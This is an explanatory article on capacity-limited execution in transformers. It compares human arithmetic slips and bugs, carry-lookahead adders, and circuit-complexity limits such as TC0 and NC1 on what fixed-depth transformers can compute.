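# Capacity-limited execution in transformers: how a correct algorithm can fail on long or large inputs

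## Slips, bugs and how a transformer computes

Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, can learn procedures such as adding long numbers or tracking the moves in a game. They often get short problems right but longer problems of the same type wrong. One explanation is capacity-limited execution, in which a network has the correct procedure but too few resources to carry it out on some inputs. Psychologists had earlier described two other kinds of error in people: slips, in which someone knows what to do but does something else, and bugs, in which someone faithfully follows a wrong rule.

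### Slips

The psychologist Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In one of his examples, a driver plans to go to the fish store, and the route there is the same as the route home except for one turn. If the plan to make that turn is not active enough when the driver reaches the junction, the driver goes home out of habit.

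Norman explains slips with schemas, organized units of memory that control actions. An intention activates one high-level schema, which activates others for the parts of the action. Each of these runs when the situation matches its conditions well enough and its own activation is high enough. Errors can enter at three points. First, a person may misjudge the situation while forming the intention, as when someone types text into an editor that is waiting for commands. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" in the wrong mode destroyed the whole manuscript and the ability to undo the damage. Second, the wrong schema may become active, or the right one may lose activation. Third, the right schemas may run in the wrong order, which is how spoonerisms arise. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection.

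Slips have causes and fall into patterns, so they are only loosely "random". But the driver knew the way to the fish store, and might well get there the next day. In arithmetic and similar skills, a slip is an unintended error in carrying out a known procedure, which even experts make, and it does not recur reliably on the same problem. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) gives the example of a student who writes 7 − 3 = 5. It reports the common opinion that such errors come from noise in human information processing.

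### Bugs

Other errors come from consistently following a wrong procedure, though they can look like carelessness. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that he did arithmetic at random. Given a word problem that came down to 2975 + 1828, he answered 3191. He had set up the sum correctly, but the teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. So 5 + 8 = 13 gave him a 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 = 17 gave another 1, and 2 + 1 gave 3. He made the same mistake in multiplication.

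A bug is a wrong rule in the procedure, and it produces predictable wrong answers whenever it applies. Brown and Burton's best-known examples, which they published more fully in 1978, come from children's subtraction. One common bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, regardless of which is on top, so the child never borrows and has no reason to suspect that a step is missing. For 15300 − 9522, the child starts at the right and writes 2 for 0 above 2, 2 again for the next 0 above 2, 2 for 3 above 5, and 4 for 5 above 9, then brings down the leading 1. The child's answer is 14222, and the correct answer is 5778.

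To find such rules automatically, Brown and colleagues broke subtraction into component procedures, such as lining up the numbers, moving from column to column, deciding whether to borrow, and borrowing across a zero. They wrote an average of two or three faulty versions of each procedure. A program then substituted the faulty versions, alone and in combination, ran the altered subtraction on the problems a student had done, and recorded which alterations reproduced the student's answers.

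BUGGY, a game for training teachers, used the same machinery. The computer played a pupil with a hidden bug, and the teachers set it problems until they thought they knew the rule. They had to answer five new problems exactly as the pupil would. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13 and decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit back into the same column. That rule gives 13 for 17 + 5 and 51 for 21 + 39, but the pupil answered 15 to the second problem because it was adding all the digits together. The team had tested its idea only on problems much like the first one, where the two rules agree.

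Burton later wrote DEBUGGY, a program that automated the analysis. VanLehn reports that it processed the work of thousands of students learning subtraction and found 76 different bugs. If a student made no slips, the altered procedure had to match the student's answers on the whole test digit for digit. It also had to predict answers to new problems. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, describes a bug in which a child borrowing across a zero forgets to change the zero to a nine. A child with this bug should answer 305 − 117 with 98 instead of 188, but should still get 315 − 117 right. The description "has trouble with zeros" would predict which problems the child gets wrong, but not the answers the child will write.

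*The Trouble With Error Patterns*, a study that compared computer diagnosis with a richer clinical assessment, reports that the computer systems could not diagnose about half of children. Some of those children may have slipped often, and others may have followed rules that nobody had catalogued. Bugs describe many errors well, but it would be a stretch to say they describe most.

Young and O'Shea (1981) provided independent evidence that simple rule changes can explain many subtraction errors. They modeled subtraction as a production system, a set of rules that each pair a condition with an action. They left out individual rules, or added rules that belong to other arithmetic tasks, and compared the results with ten-year-olds' answers to more than 1,500 problems. The altered rule sets accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that were not simply misremembered number facts. The usual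 view at the time blamed poor recall of those facts, made worse by fatigue or lack of concentration. *Production system model of skill-correction* (Ireson-Paine, 1996) summarizes the alternative view that a teacher should regard the child as faithfully following a wrong algorithm, not as failing to follow the right one. If the child is using a rule with the wrong condition, such as "always borrow", more drill on borrowing may entrench it.

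### How a learner comes to have a bug

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, proposed that many of these wrong rules begin as improvisations. Suppose a child's procedure lacks the rule for when to borrow, perhaps because the class has not reached it. The child meets a column with 3 above 5 and tries to take 5 from 3, which the child knows is impossible. Brown and VanLehn call this an impasse. A computer program would stop here with an error message, but a child taking a test will usually improvise a way to continue.

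In the theory, different ways out of the same impasse produce different bugs. A child who skips the column leaves a blank in the answer, and one who gives up stops the problem there. Swapping the two digits produces the smaller-from-larger bug that turned 15300 − 9522 into 14222. A child who thinks about apples, and reasons that taking five from three leaves none, writes zero. Learners also have a sense of what a proper answer looks like, which the theory uses to rule out some patches. Skipping the column is ruled out, for example, because an answer with a hole in the middle looks wrong, although some children do skip it.

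Brown and VanLehn tested the idea by deleting rules from a correct procedure, one at a time, and applying every permitted repair. This gave 33 procedures. Children were already known to use 21 of these, ten were new predictions, one was correct subtraction, and one was absurd. The absurd one borrowed perfectly, even across zeros, but could only do the units column. The catalog then held 89 bugs, so the theory accounted for fewer than a quarter of them. An extension with nine hand-picked trigger conditions roughly doubled the coverage, but they declined to adopt it because a theory so easy to adjust would fit almost any data.

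The account does better at explaining why children's bugs change, which the computing metaphor had obscured. Unlike a bug in a program, a child's bug may give way to a different one within days, or even halfway through a test. Brown and VanLehn expected the bugs that replace one another to be different repairs of a single impasse, and VanLehn gives an example. The textbooks in his sample introduced borrowing with two-column problems only. In such problems the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one, so the pupil can't tell which description matters. In 365 − 109, the two descriptions pick out different columns. A pupil who borrows from the leftmost column gets 166, one who skips the decrement gets 266, and one who borrows from the neighboring column gets the correct answer, 256. One pupil used all three methods on a single test.

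This makes recurrence a less reliable way to tell a bug from a slip. Each patch gives predictable answers while the pupil keeps using it, but the pupil may switch patches, and one of them may even happen to be right. The gap in the procedure remains even when the patch changes. An investigator therefore has to work out what procedure the pupil has, and repeating one question will not always reveal it.

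### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or short strings of digits. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that in large models has thousands of entries. It also uses each token's position. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer consists mainly of an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a small network, which then processes each position separately. Designers choose the number of layers before training begins. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96.

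After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program then picks the next token, either by taking the highest-scoring one or by a weighted random draw. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one output token. To produce more text, the program appends the new token to the input and runs the network again.

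Attention is how a position obtains information from elsewhere in the text. The position doing the looking computes a vector called a query. Every position it can look at supplies a key, which the network compares with the query, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. In a language model these are normally the current position and the ones before it. For a query q and the key kⱼ at position j, the score is

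sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

where q · kⱼ is the dot product, larger when the two vectors point the same way, and d is the length of the vectors. The softmax function converts the scores into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights are all positive and add up to one. The result of the attention step is the average of the values under these weights:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

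If three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are about 7.39, 1 and 1. The first position therefore receives a weight of 7.39 / 9.39, or about 0.79, and the other two about 0.11 each. If the first value is 1 and the others are 0, the output is about 0.79. Attention returns a blend of values, usually dominated by the best match, whereas an ordinary program that reads a memory cell gets only the contents of that cell. A layer normally runs many such calculations in parallel, each with its own way of forming queries, keys and values.

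The computer stores each of these quantities in a limited number of bits, commonly sixteen, or fewer in compressed models. Sixteen bits can represent at most 65,536 different values, so the hardware rounds the result of each calculation to one of them.

A model can spread a calculation over many forward passes by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For 365 − 109, it might write that 5 is less than 9, that one ten moves to the units column, that 15 − 9 is 6, and so on to 256. The model runs one forward pass for each token it writes, and each pass can use the tokens written before it. The written steps serve the same purpose as the crossed-out digits and small raised 1s on a pupil's worksheet.

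### What it means for a network to carry out an algorithm

An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps that gives the right answer to every problem of its kind. Training a transformer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the training data. Any procedure the transformer has lies in the combined effect of those weights, not in a stored list of steps.

One can credit a network with an algorithm if its answers always match the algorithm's. DEBUGGY uses the same method. But any test covers finitely many problems, and different rules can agree on all of them. For example, borrowing from the next column and borrowing from the leftmost column give the same answer on every two-column problem. VanLehn insisted that a bug is a notation for systematic errors and does not explain them.

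A stricter standard is to check the network's internal computation. If the network really borrows, some pattern in its internal numbers should represent whether a given column has lent a ten, and later layers should use that pattern. Researchers can test this by overwriting the pattern. In 365 − 109, for example, the tens column lends one to the units. If researchers change only the record of that loan, so that the tens digit stays at 6, the output should change from 256 to 266. A network that passes such tests for every step implements the steps of the algorithm and connects them correctly, at least on the problems tested.

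The two older kinds of error, slips and bugs, carry over to networks with some adjustment. A network whose weights encode "take the smaller digit from the larger" has a bug in the full sense. The closest thing to a slip occurs when the sampling program randomly picks a wrong token even though the right one had the highest score, and a second run is often correct. The school method of subtraction works for numbers of any length, but the network that carries it out has the same layers and the same number of bits whether the numbers have three digits or three thousand.

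## What capacity-limited execution is

Execution is capacity-limited when three conditions hold. The procedure gives the right answer for every input if it runs to the end. The system running it has a fixed limit, B, on some resource. Finally, the failures are systematic, meaning that the system is reliable when the amount of the resource that input x requires, d(x), is at most B, and may fail when d(x) > B.

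A resource is anything an execution uses up or depends on. In a transformer, the relevant resources are depth (the number of sequential computations, limited by the number of layers), the precision of the stored numbers, how sharply attention can pick out one position, and the number of steps the model writes out.

### Three ways to get 99995 + 7 wrong

Adding 7 to 99995 gives 100002 and takes five carries. In the units column, 5 + 7 = 12, so we carry the 1. In each of the next four columns, 9 + 0 plus the carried 1 is 10, so we carry a 1 again.

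An adder that follows the right procedure but drops each carry with 1% probability would get this sum right about 95% of the time, since 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. Its wrong answers would depend on which carry it dropped. Dropping the first gives 99992, dropping the last gives 2, and dropping one in between gives 99902, 99002 or 90002. These errors are slips, so a second attempt will usually be correct.

An adder that never carries writes 2 in the units column, copies the four nines, and answers 99992 every time. Its rule is wrong for small numbers too, so it gives 12 for 15 + 7.

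The limited adder computes all its carries in parallel, using a standard method called carry-lookahead. *A logarithmic-depth quantum carry-lookahead adder* describes the method for binary numbers, and the decimal version is similar. Each column starts with a record based on its own two digits. If they add to 10 or more, the column will send a carry whatever arrives from the right. If they add to 8 or less, it will not send one. If they add to 9, it will pass on whatever arrives, so the record remains open.

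The adder then works in rounds. In each round, every column with an open record copies the record of the block of columns just to the right of its own block. A record covers two columns after one round, four after two rounds, and 2ʳ after r rounds.

Suppose the adder stops after two rounds and treats any record that is still open as "no carry". In 99995 + 7, the fourth column from the right has a record that reaches back to the units, so it correctly sends a carry. The fifth column's record reaches back only to the second column, and each of those four columns adds up to 9, so the record is still open. The adder therefore sends no carry out of the fifth column and gives 000002 instead of 100002.

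The same adder gets 9995 + 7 right because the carry has one fewer column to cross. Adding a third round that repeats the operation of the first two would also let it answer 100002, without changing any rule.

| | Slipping adder | Buggy adder | Limited adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to 99995 + 7 | Usually 100002, otherwise one of several wrong answers | 99992 | 2 |
| Same sum again | Usually right | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer |
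| Larger inputs | Errors gradually become more common as the number of carries grows | Wrong at any size if the sum has a carry | Right until a carry has to cross four or more columns of nines, then wrong |
| A third round | Still drops carries at random | Still gives 99992 | Gives 100002 |

An input is "large" for the limited adder when a carry has to travel far. The adder can correctly add 12345678 and 11111111 because no column carries. It may also get an input that exceeds the limit right by luck. In 99990 + 7, the fifth column's record covers only the four nines after two rounds, so it is still open. The adder defaults to no carry from this column, which happens to be correct.

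One wrong answer is not enough to tell which adder produced it, since the slipping adder will occasionally answer 99992 or 2. Testing on random sums can also mislead, because a carry rarely has to pass through four nines in a row. On pairs of ten-digit numbers with random digits, the limited adder is right about 99.97% of the time, compared with about 95% for the slipping adder. It is easier to identify the limited adder by testing it on sums chosen to exceed its limit. For 999995 + 7, for example, it should answer exactly 900002.

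### The same behavior from a different device

George Miller and Noam Chomsky set out the underlying idea in 1963, in *Finitary Models of Language Users*. They observed that someone can know the rules of arithmetic perfectly and still get many calculations wrong when working in their head. They then imagined two devices, one that stores the rules of arithmetic but has only enough working space for some sums, and another that is designed to do only those sums. Both give the same answers, but with more memory the first can do harder sums "without additional instruction", while the second needs a redesign. Miller and Chomsky thought only the first could model a person, because people do better with memory aids such as pencil and paper.

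So the definition depends on more than behavior. A table of answers to every sum within the limited adder's range would match the adder on those sums, but another round would not extend the table's range. One could still object that the limited adder's real procedure is "do two rounds and stop", which is wrong for some sums.

Engineers build adders that have the same weakness. A ripple-carry adder, the simplest kind, passes each carry along one column at a time. If the circuit runs too fast for its voltage, the computer reads the answer before a long carry has arrived. Kedem and Muntimadugu (2016), in *Mathematical Modeling of General Inaccurate Adders*, analyzed such circuits, which designers may accept because they save energy. For adders that may lose a carry but never produce a false one, they showed under two mild assumptions that the errors depend only on the sum's carry chains, the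 runs of columns through which a carry travels. For 64-bit numbers, an engineer can calculate the average error from 2,080 possible chains instead of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of numbers. In the ripple-carry design, an error always makes the answer too small.

These errors are fully systematic, even though the circuit is a correct adder that would finish if it had more time. Kedem and Muntimadugu point out that other circuits in the same class are wrong by design and would lose carries at any speed. Telling the two kinds apart requires inspecting the circuit or testing it with a slower clock.

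### Resource limits and data limits

Norman and the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow introduced a similar distinction to the study of attention in 1975, in *On Data-limited and Resource-limited Processes*. As Bien (1980) defines their terms in *A Preliminary Study on Linguistic Implications of Control in Natural Language Understanding*, a process is resource-limited when more resources would improve performance, and data-limited when performance does not depend on resources. By resources, Norman and Bobrow meant such things as processing effort, memory capacity and communication channels.

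Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, use the example of counting the roosters and hens in a barnyard. The person counting can choose how much attention and working memory to give the task, but can't control the light. Closer attention should improve the count in good light, but no amount of attention will help if it is too dark to tell a rooster from a hen.

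Most tasks are resource-limited up to some point and data-limited beyond it. Norman and Bobrow drew this as a curve of performance against resources, reproduced in Smith's *Resource Allocation Theory* (2003). Below some minimum, adding resources doesn't improve performance. At the minimum, performance jumps to a base level and then climbs, perhaps with a plateau where the next improvement requires another minimum amount. Once no useful processing remains, the curve flattens permanently and the task becomes data-limited.

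The limited adder has a curve of this kind, with the number of rounds as its resource. On pairs of random ten-digit numbers, it gets about 65% of sums right with no rounds, 96% with one and 99.97% with two. With three rounds it gets about one sum in 110 million wrong, and with four or more it is always right. For a single sum, the curve is a step instead of a smooth rise. For example, the adder gets 99995 + 7 wrong with fewer than three rounds and right with three or more.

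The buggy adder's curve is flat from the beginning, so the adder is data-limited by the definition above, although nothing is wrong with the numbers it receives. Norman and Bobrow separated limits in the incoming signal from limits in what memory supplies, and a wrong rule is closer to the second. A flat curve therefore shows that more resources won't help, but not whether the problem is in the input or the procedure.

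Navon and Gopher made the idea of demand more precise. They write performance as a function of the resources invested and the fixed features of the task and the person, such as the light or the person's skill. The demand is the amount of resources that a given level of performance requires. The supply equals the demand, or all the resources the person has if that is less. Demand therefore depends on the standard of success as well as on the task. Two rounds are enough for someone who needs only the last five digits of 99995 + 7, because 00002 gets those digits right.

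Rensink and Provan (1991) later criticized resource explanations in *The Analysis of Resource-limited Vision Systems*, writing that the early work, including Norman and Bobrow's, did not deliver the insights its supporters had hoped for. They cite Navon's 1984 argument that limits such as memory or channel capacity could never yield clear conclusions about how the mind works. A resource explanation is circular if the only evidence that someone ran out of a mental resource is that they failed. Rensink and Provan preferred to start from the time and space that a computation requires, which one can analyze without knowing what kind of processor performs it. Circularity is less of a problem for circuits and neural networks, because one can count their rounds, layers or bits before looking at any errors.

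### People who know the procedure

Mental arithmetic may show capacity limits in people. *Categorical and continuous* reports that adults are slower and make more errors when a sum such as 38 + 26 requires a carry. *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic* notes that researchers attribute this to a heavier load on working memory, the short-term store that holds information in use. But a carry also adds a step, which gives people another chance to make a mistake. Stronger evidence would keep the procedure the same and change only the load.

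Byrne and Bovair did this in a 1997 experiment, which *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) summarizes. Participants played a computer game in which they destroyed enemy ships by following a fixed procedure. They had to switch on a "Tracker" before firing and switch it off once the ship was destroyed. Forgetting to switch it off is a postcompletion error, which means omitting a last step after achieving the main goal, such as leaving the original in a photocopier after making a copy.

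Some participants had to remember letters while they played. Byrne and Bovair also measured everyone's working memory capacity. High-capacity participants without this extra load forgot the last step about 15% of the time, and low-capacity participants with it forgot the step about 75% of the time. The other two groups, high capacity with the load and low capacity without it, did not differ significantly from each other. Byrne and Bovair suggested that under load, the intention to do the last step is more likely to drop out of working memory once the ship is gone.

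The changes that reduced the error also suggest that a lack of knowledge did not cause it. In later studies with the same game, a cue that appeared just before the last step eliminated the error, while a static cue that appeared earlier made no reliable difference. Moving the step before the main goal also eliminated the error. Praise and retraining did no better than practice alone. In a different task, operating a simulated doughnut machine, Li and colleagues found that people forgot the final cleaning step more often when an interruption came immediately before it.

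Even so, this error is an imperfect example of capacity-limited execution. Participants in the worst group still remembered the step about a quarter of the time, and Byrne and Bovair classed the error as a slip. A shortage of working memory appears to make a slip more likely in people, whereas the limited adder fails on 99995 + 7 every time.

Sentence comprehension shows a similar gradual decline. English grammar allows clauses inside clauses, as in "the report that the auditor that the board hired wrote was late". *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that limits on working memory make such sentences harder with each added level. By contrast, "John ate apple the" is wrong because it breaks a rule of grammar. For one class of grammars, Miller and Chomsky had shown how to build a device that can analyze sentences up to any chosen number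 of levels. The grammar stays the same, and the device can handle more levels when it has more working space.

However, an error that many people share need not come from a capacity limit. Giannouli (2013), in *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, asked 300 university students to add 1,000 + 40 + 1,000 + 30 + 1,000 + 20 + 1,000 + 10 mentally as the numbers appeared one at a time. The answer is 4,100, but 184 students wrote 5,000. The error had no detectable link with memory span, and showing the numbers for longer made no significant difference. Giannouli suggests that the students wrongly expected the last change to fall in the thousands, as the earlier ones had, which would make the error closer to a misapplied rule than to a capacity limit.

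### Language models and a borderline case

Chomsky described this contrast as one between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), apply these terms to language models and warn against assuming that a failed test always shows a missing ability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists the other causes of failure they identify: extra task demands, computational limitations and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

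Capacity-limited execution is a computational limitation, and one way performance can fall short of competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another, in which a model gives the right completion a higher probability but cannot answer a test in the required format. Models that miscount the letters in "strawberry" have a different problem. They may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* compares this to a limit of perception. In Norman and Bobrow's terms, it is closer to a data limit.

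Addition in language models is a closer match to the limited adder. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to produce the first digit before it has written any of the carries. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on the units, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The correct answer is 402, but a system that misses the carry will begin with 3. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) proposed that models look only one column ahead and have to guess when that column adds up to 9.

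The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small models from 2023 and 2024 that write one digit at a time. They trained simple classifiers to read the later digits of the answer from the models' internal vectors while the models were producing the hundreds digit. The classifiers recovered the units digit less than 24% of the time and did notably better on the tens digit. The models' mistakes fitted this pattern. Their hundreds digits were mostly right when the tens column alone determined whether there was a carry into the hundreds, but much less reliable when the tens digits added up to 9, whether or not the units column produced a carry.

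Baeumel and colleagues also calculated that such a guesser should get 97.4% of first digits right, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. Their calculation treats all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 comes up one time in ten, so the prediction should be about 95%, which fits Mistral's lowest score better than Gemma's. The selected problems are therefore better evidence than the match in overall accuracy.

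This error is harder to classify. The models might have a correct method that stops after one column, or they might have learned a rule that only ever uses the next column, which would be a bug. Baeumel and colleagues call it a heuristic. Each of these networks has about 30 layers, so limited depth probably does not explain why they don't use a second column.

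## Bounded depth: what a fixed number of layers can compute

The layers of a transformer run one after another, so their number limits how many dependent steps fit into one forward pass. How much this limit matters depends on the task, because people do many things step by step that a parallel machine could do in a few rounds.

### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. The task is to say where each cup is after n swaps. The obvious method is to follow the swaps in order, which takes n steps.

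A faster method works on the whole list at once. It first turns each swap into a record of where the cup in each position goes. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives the record 2 1 3 4 5, because the cup in position 1 moves to 2, the cup in position 2 moves to 1, and the others stay. Swapping positions 2 and 3 gives 1 3 2 4 5. To combine the two records, the method follows each cup through both. The first cup goes to position 2 and then to 3, the second goes to 1 and stays there, and the third stays and then moves to 2, so the combined record is 3 1 2 4 5.

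If the next two swaps exchange positions 1 and 4, then positions 3 and 5, their combined record is 4 2 5 1 3. A second round joins the two combined records into 5 4 2 1 3, so a ball that starts under the first cup ends up in position 5.

The method has to keep the swaps in order but can group them in any way, so it can combine every neighboring pair at the same time. Sixteen swaps become eight records, then four, two and one, which takes four rounds. For n swaps, the method needs log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a million swaps need only 20. The records never get longer, because five cups have only 120 arrangements.

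A system that stops after three rounds fails on 16 swaps in the same way that the limited adder failed on 99995 + 7. It has one correct record for the first eight swaps and another for the last eight, but no round left to combine them. Tracking n swaps takes log₂ n rounds, so the number of rounds needed grows with the input while the system's limit stays at three.

This only shows that one particular method needs log₂ n rounds. Proving that a fixed number of layers is too few requires ruling out every other method, which is much harder.

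### Circuits

Complexity theorists study this question with Boolean circuits. A circuit consists of gates, connected without loops, that each compute one bit from the input or from the outputs of earlier gates. A circuit's size is how many gates it has. Its depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output, and those gates have to work one after another.

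Each circuit handles inputs of a single length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for every length n. Theorists usually require that one simple program generate the whole family, a condition called uniformity. Without it, a family could have the answers to unsolvable problems built into it. In the three classes below, circuit size is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

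| Class | Gates | Depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Constant | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Constant | Adding n numbers |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Proportional to log n | Tracking five cups |

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, so it can count. Every AC0 problem is also in TC0, and every TC0 problem is in NC1. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because no AC0 circuit family can compute the majority of n bits. Nobody has proved that TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1.

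Addition is in AC0 because a circuit can compute every carry without rounds. A column sends out a carry if it adds up to 10 or more, or if some column to its right does and every column after that one, up to and including the original column, adds up to exactly 9. For the last carry in 99995 + 7, one AND gate can check all five columns at once. For each carry, a circuit for n-digit numbers uses one such gate per possible starting column and combines their outputs with an OR. Producing all the carries takes roughly n²/2 AND gates, but the circuit's depth is the same for any n. The limited adder needed more rounds for longer carries only because it combined two records at a time.

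*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theoretical limits, states that transformers with a constant number of layers cannot compute multi-digit addition without writing out intermediate steps. The circuit bounds it cites do not support this claim, because they place transformers inside TC0 and so can only rule out problems outside TC0. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) lists adding two numbers among the operations that do not even require majority gates, and places multiplication and division in TC0 as well. No theorem about depth predicts that a transformer will fail at long addition, though it may still fail because of what it learned or how it stores numbers.

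### Turning a transformer into a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved the central result in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers if each internal value has O(log n) bits. Here n is the number of input tokens, and O(log n) means at most some fixed multiple of log n. That is enough bits to number every position in the input (11 bits for GPT-3's 2,048 tokens), but too few to copy a long input into a single vector, so the network has to spread its work over many positions.

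The simulation goes through a layer one operation at a time. Chiang gives a detailed version:

1. To compute queries, keys and scores, the circuit multiplies and adds pairs of numbers. The number of operations per score depends on the length of the vectors, which does not change with n.
2. For the exponentials in the softmax, it adds up enough terms of a standard series to reach the required precision.
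3. For the attention weights and the weighted average, it adds n numbers together and divides. Adding n numbers at constant depth is where the circuit needs majority gates.
4. For the small network that follows attention, it performs a fixed number of further operations at each position.

Each operation has a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size, and the circuits for different positions run in parallel. One layer therefore has some constant depth D, and L layers have depth L × D. A longer input makes the circuit wider but doesn't change its depth. If D were 50, a 96-layer network would become a circuit of depth 4,800 whether the input had 100 tokens or 100,000.

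Increasing numerical precision does not take a transformer outside TC0. Chiang extended the result to numbers whose bit count grows as any fixed power of the input length n, so a network reading 1,000 tokens could store each value in a million bits. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallel processing of all positions that makes transformers fast to train, and they suggest that any equally parallel design would face a similar limit.

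Lower numerical precision does limit what a transformer can compute. If the number of bits stays constant while the input length n grows, a stored value cannot hold a count that runs up to n. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers whose input ends with a polynomial number of filler symbols, which give the network more room for parallel work. It shows that these transformers solve exactly the problems in AC0 with constant precision, and exactly those in TC0 with precision that grows at least as fast as log n. Both results require the vectors to have enough bits in total to tell the positions apart.

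AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s. That settles the cup problem at constant precision. For each 1 in the list, swap positions 1 and 2 and then positions 3 and 4. For each 0, swap positions 3 and 4 twice, which changes nothing. The first cup ends in position 2 exactly when the number of 1s is odd, so anything that tracks the cups also computes parity. No constant-precision transformer of fixed depth can therefore track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps. Real hardware does use a fixed number of bits, although 16 is more than the 11 needed to number GPT-3's positions, so log precision may describe such a model better at the lengths it handles. (The next section covers what rounding does to particular inputs.)

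### Why five cups probably need growing depth

At log precision, the argument relies on David Barrington's 1989 proof that tracking rearrangements of five objects is NC1-complete. This means that any problem in NC1 reduces to a tracking problem of polynomial length. If TC0 circuits could track the five objects, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

The proof turns logic gates into shuffles. Let shuffle X cycle the cups in positions 1, 2 and 3 (1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1) if a bit x is 1, and do nothing if x is 0. Let shuffle Y do the same for positions 3, 4 and 5 with a bit y. We then perform X, Y, the reverse of X and the reverse of Y, in that order.

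If x is 0, only Y and its reverse remain, and they cancel out. The same happens to X and its reverse if y is 0. If both bits are 1, the shuffles don't cancel, because X and Y both use position 3. Their net effect is to move the cups in positions 2, 3 and 5 in a circle (2 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2), so the final arrangement gives x AND y. This result is again a circle of three cups, so it can be an input to another gate. NOT takes one extra shuffle. Each level of gates makes the list of shuffles about four times longer, so a circuit whose depth is proportional to log n becomes a list of polynomial length.

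This construction needs at least five cups. With four, the shuffles always cancel completely after a few levels of nesting. Mathematicians call such a group of rearrangements solvable, and TC0 circuits can track four cups through any number of swaps.

Chiang also compares two tasks on formulas made of 0s, 1s and logical operations, such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). Transformers of fixed depth can check whether the brackets match, however long the formula is. But working out whether the formula is true is NC1-complete, so they cannot do it in general unless TC0 equals NC1.

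### How many layers a task needs

The TC0 theorem applies to any fixed number of layers, so it does not show what a four-layer network can do that a three-layer network can't. Other work gives specific numbers of layers.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, studied chains of lookups. The input lists pairs such as 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4, then gives a starting number from which the network has to follow the chain. They assumed that attention passes information mainly from the first number of a pair to the second and between positions that hold the same number. Under this assumption, a network with L attention layers can follow at least 2ᴸ⁻¹ − 1 steps and at most (3ᴸ⁻¹ − 1)/2, depending on the order of the pairs. For three layers, the limits are three and four steps.

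One can see why by following the information through the three layers:

- In the first layer, each pair joins up, so one position holds 1 and 2, another holds 2 and 3, and so on.
- In the second, positions that share a number merge. The final position starts with 1 and picks up 2. Elsewhere, the position for 3→4 can merge with the pairs on both sides of it, 2→3 and 4→5, and then holds everything from 2 to 5.
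- In the third, the final position finds the 2 it shares with that position and collects the 5, which is four steps from the start.

A fifth step would require some position to hold both 2 and 6 after two layers, but no position can merge more than three neighboring pairs by then. Even the fourth step depends on the order of the pairs, because a position in a language model can only look backward. The network gets only three steps unless the pair 3→4 comes after both 2→3 and 4→5 in the input. Tian and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with long vectors, and it reached the predicted maximum. The upper limit holds only for networks that obey the assumed rules, so a network that passes information some other way might exceed it.

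Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved a depth hierarchy without restricting attention to particular matching patterns. Their transformers round numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except within the sums that attention computes. They showed that such a transformer with k layers can solve exactly the problems that C-RASP programs of depth k can solve, where C-RASP is a small programming language based on counting. A program of depth 1 can compare how often symbols occur, so it can check whether a text has as many closing brackets as opening ones. With depth 2, a program can count the places where such a comparison holds, which lets it check that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the text is read from left to right.

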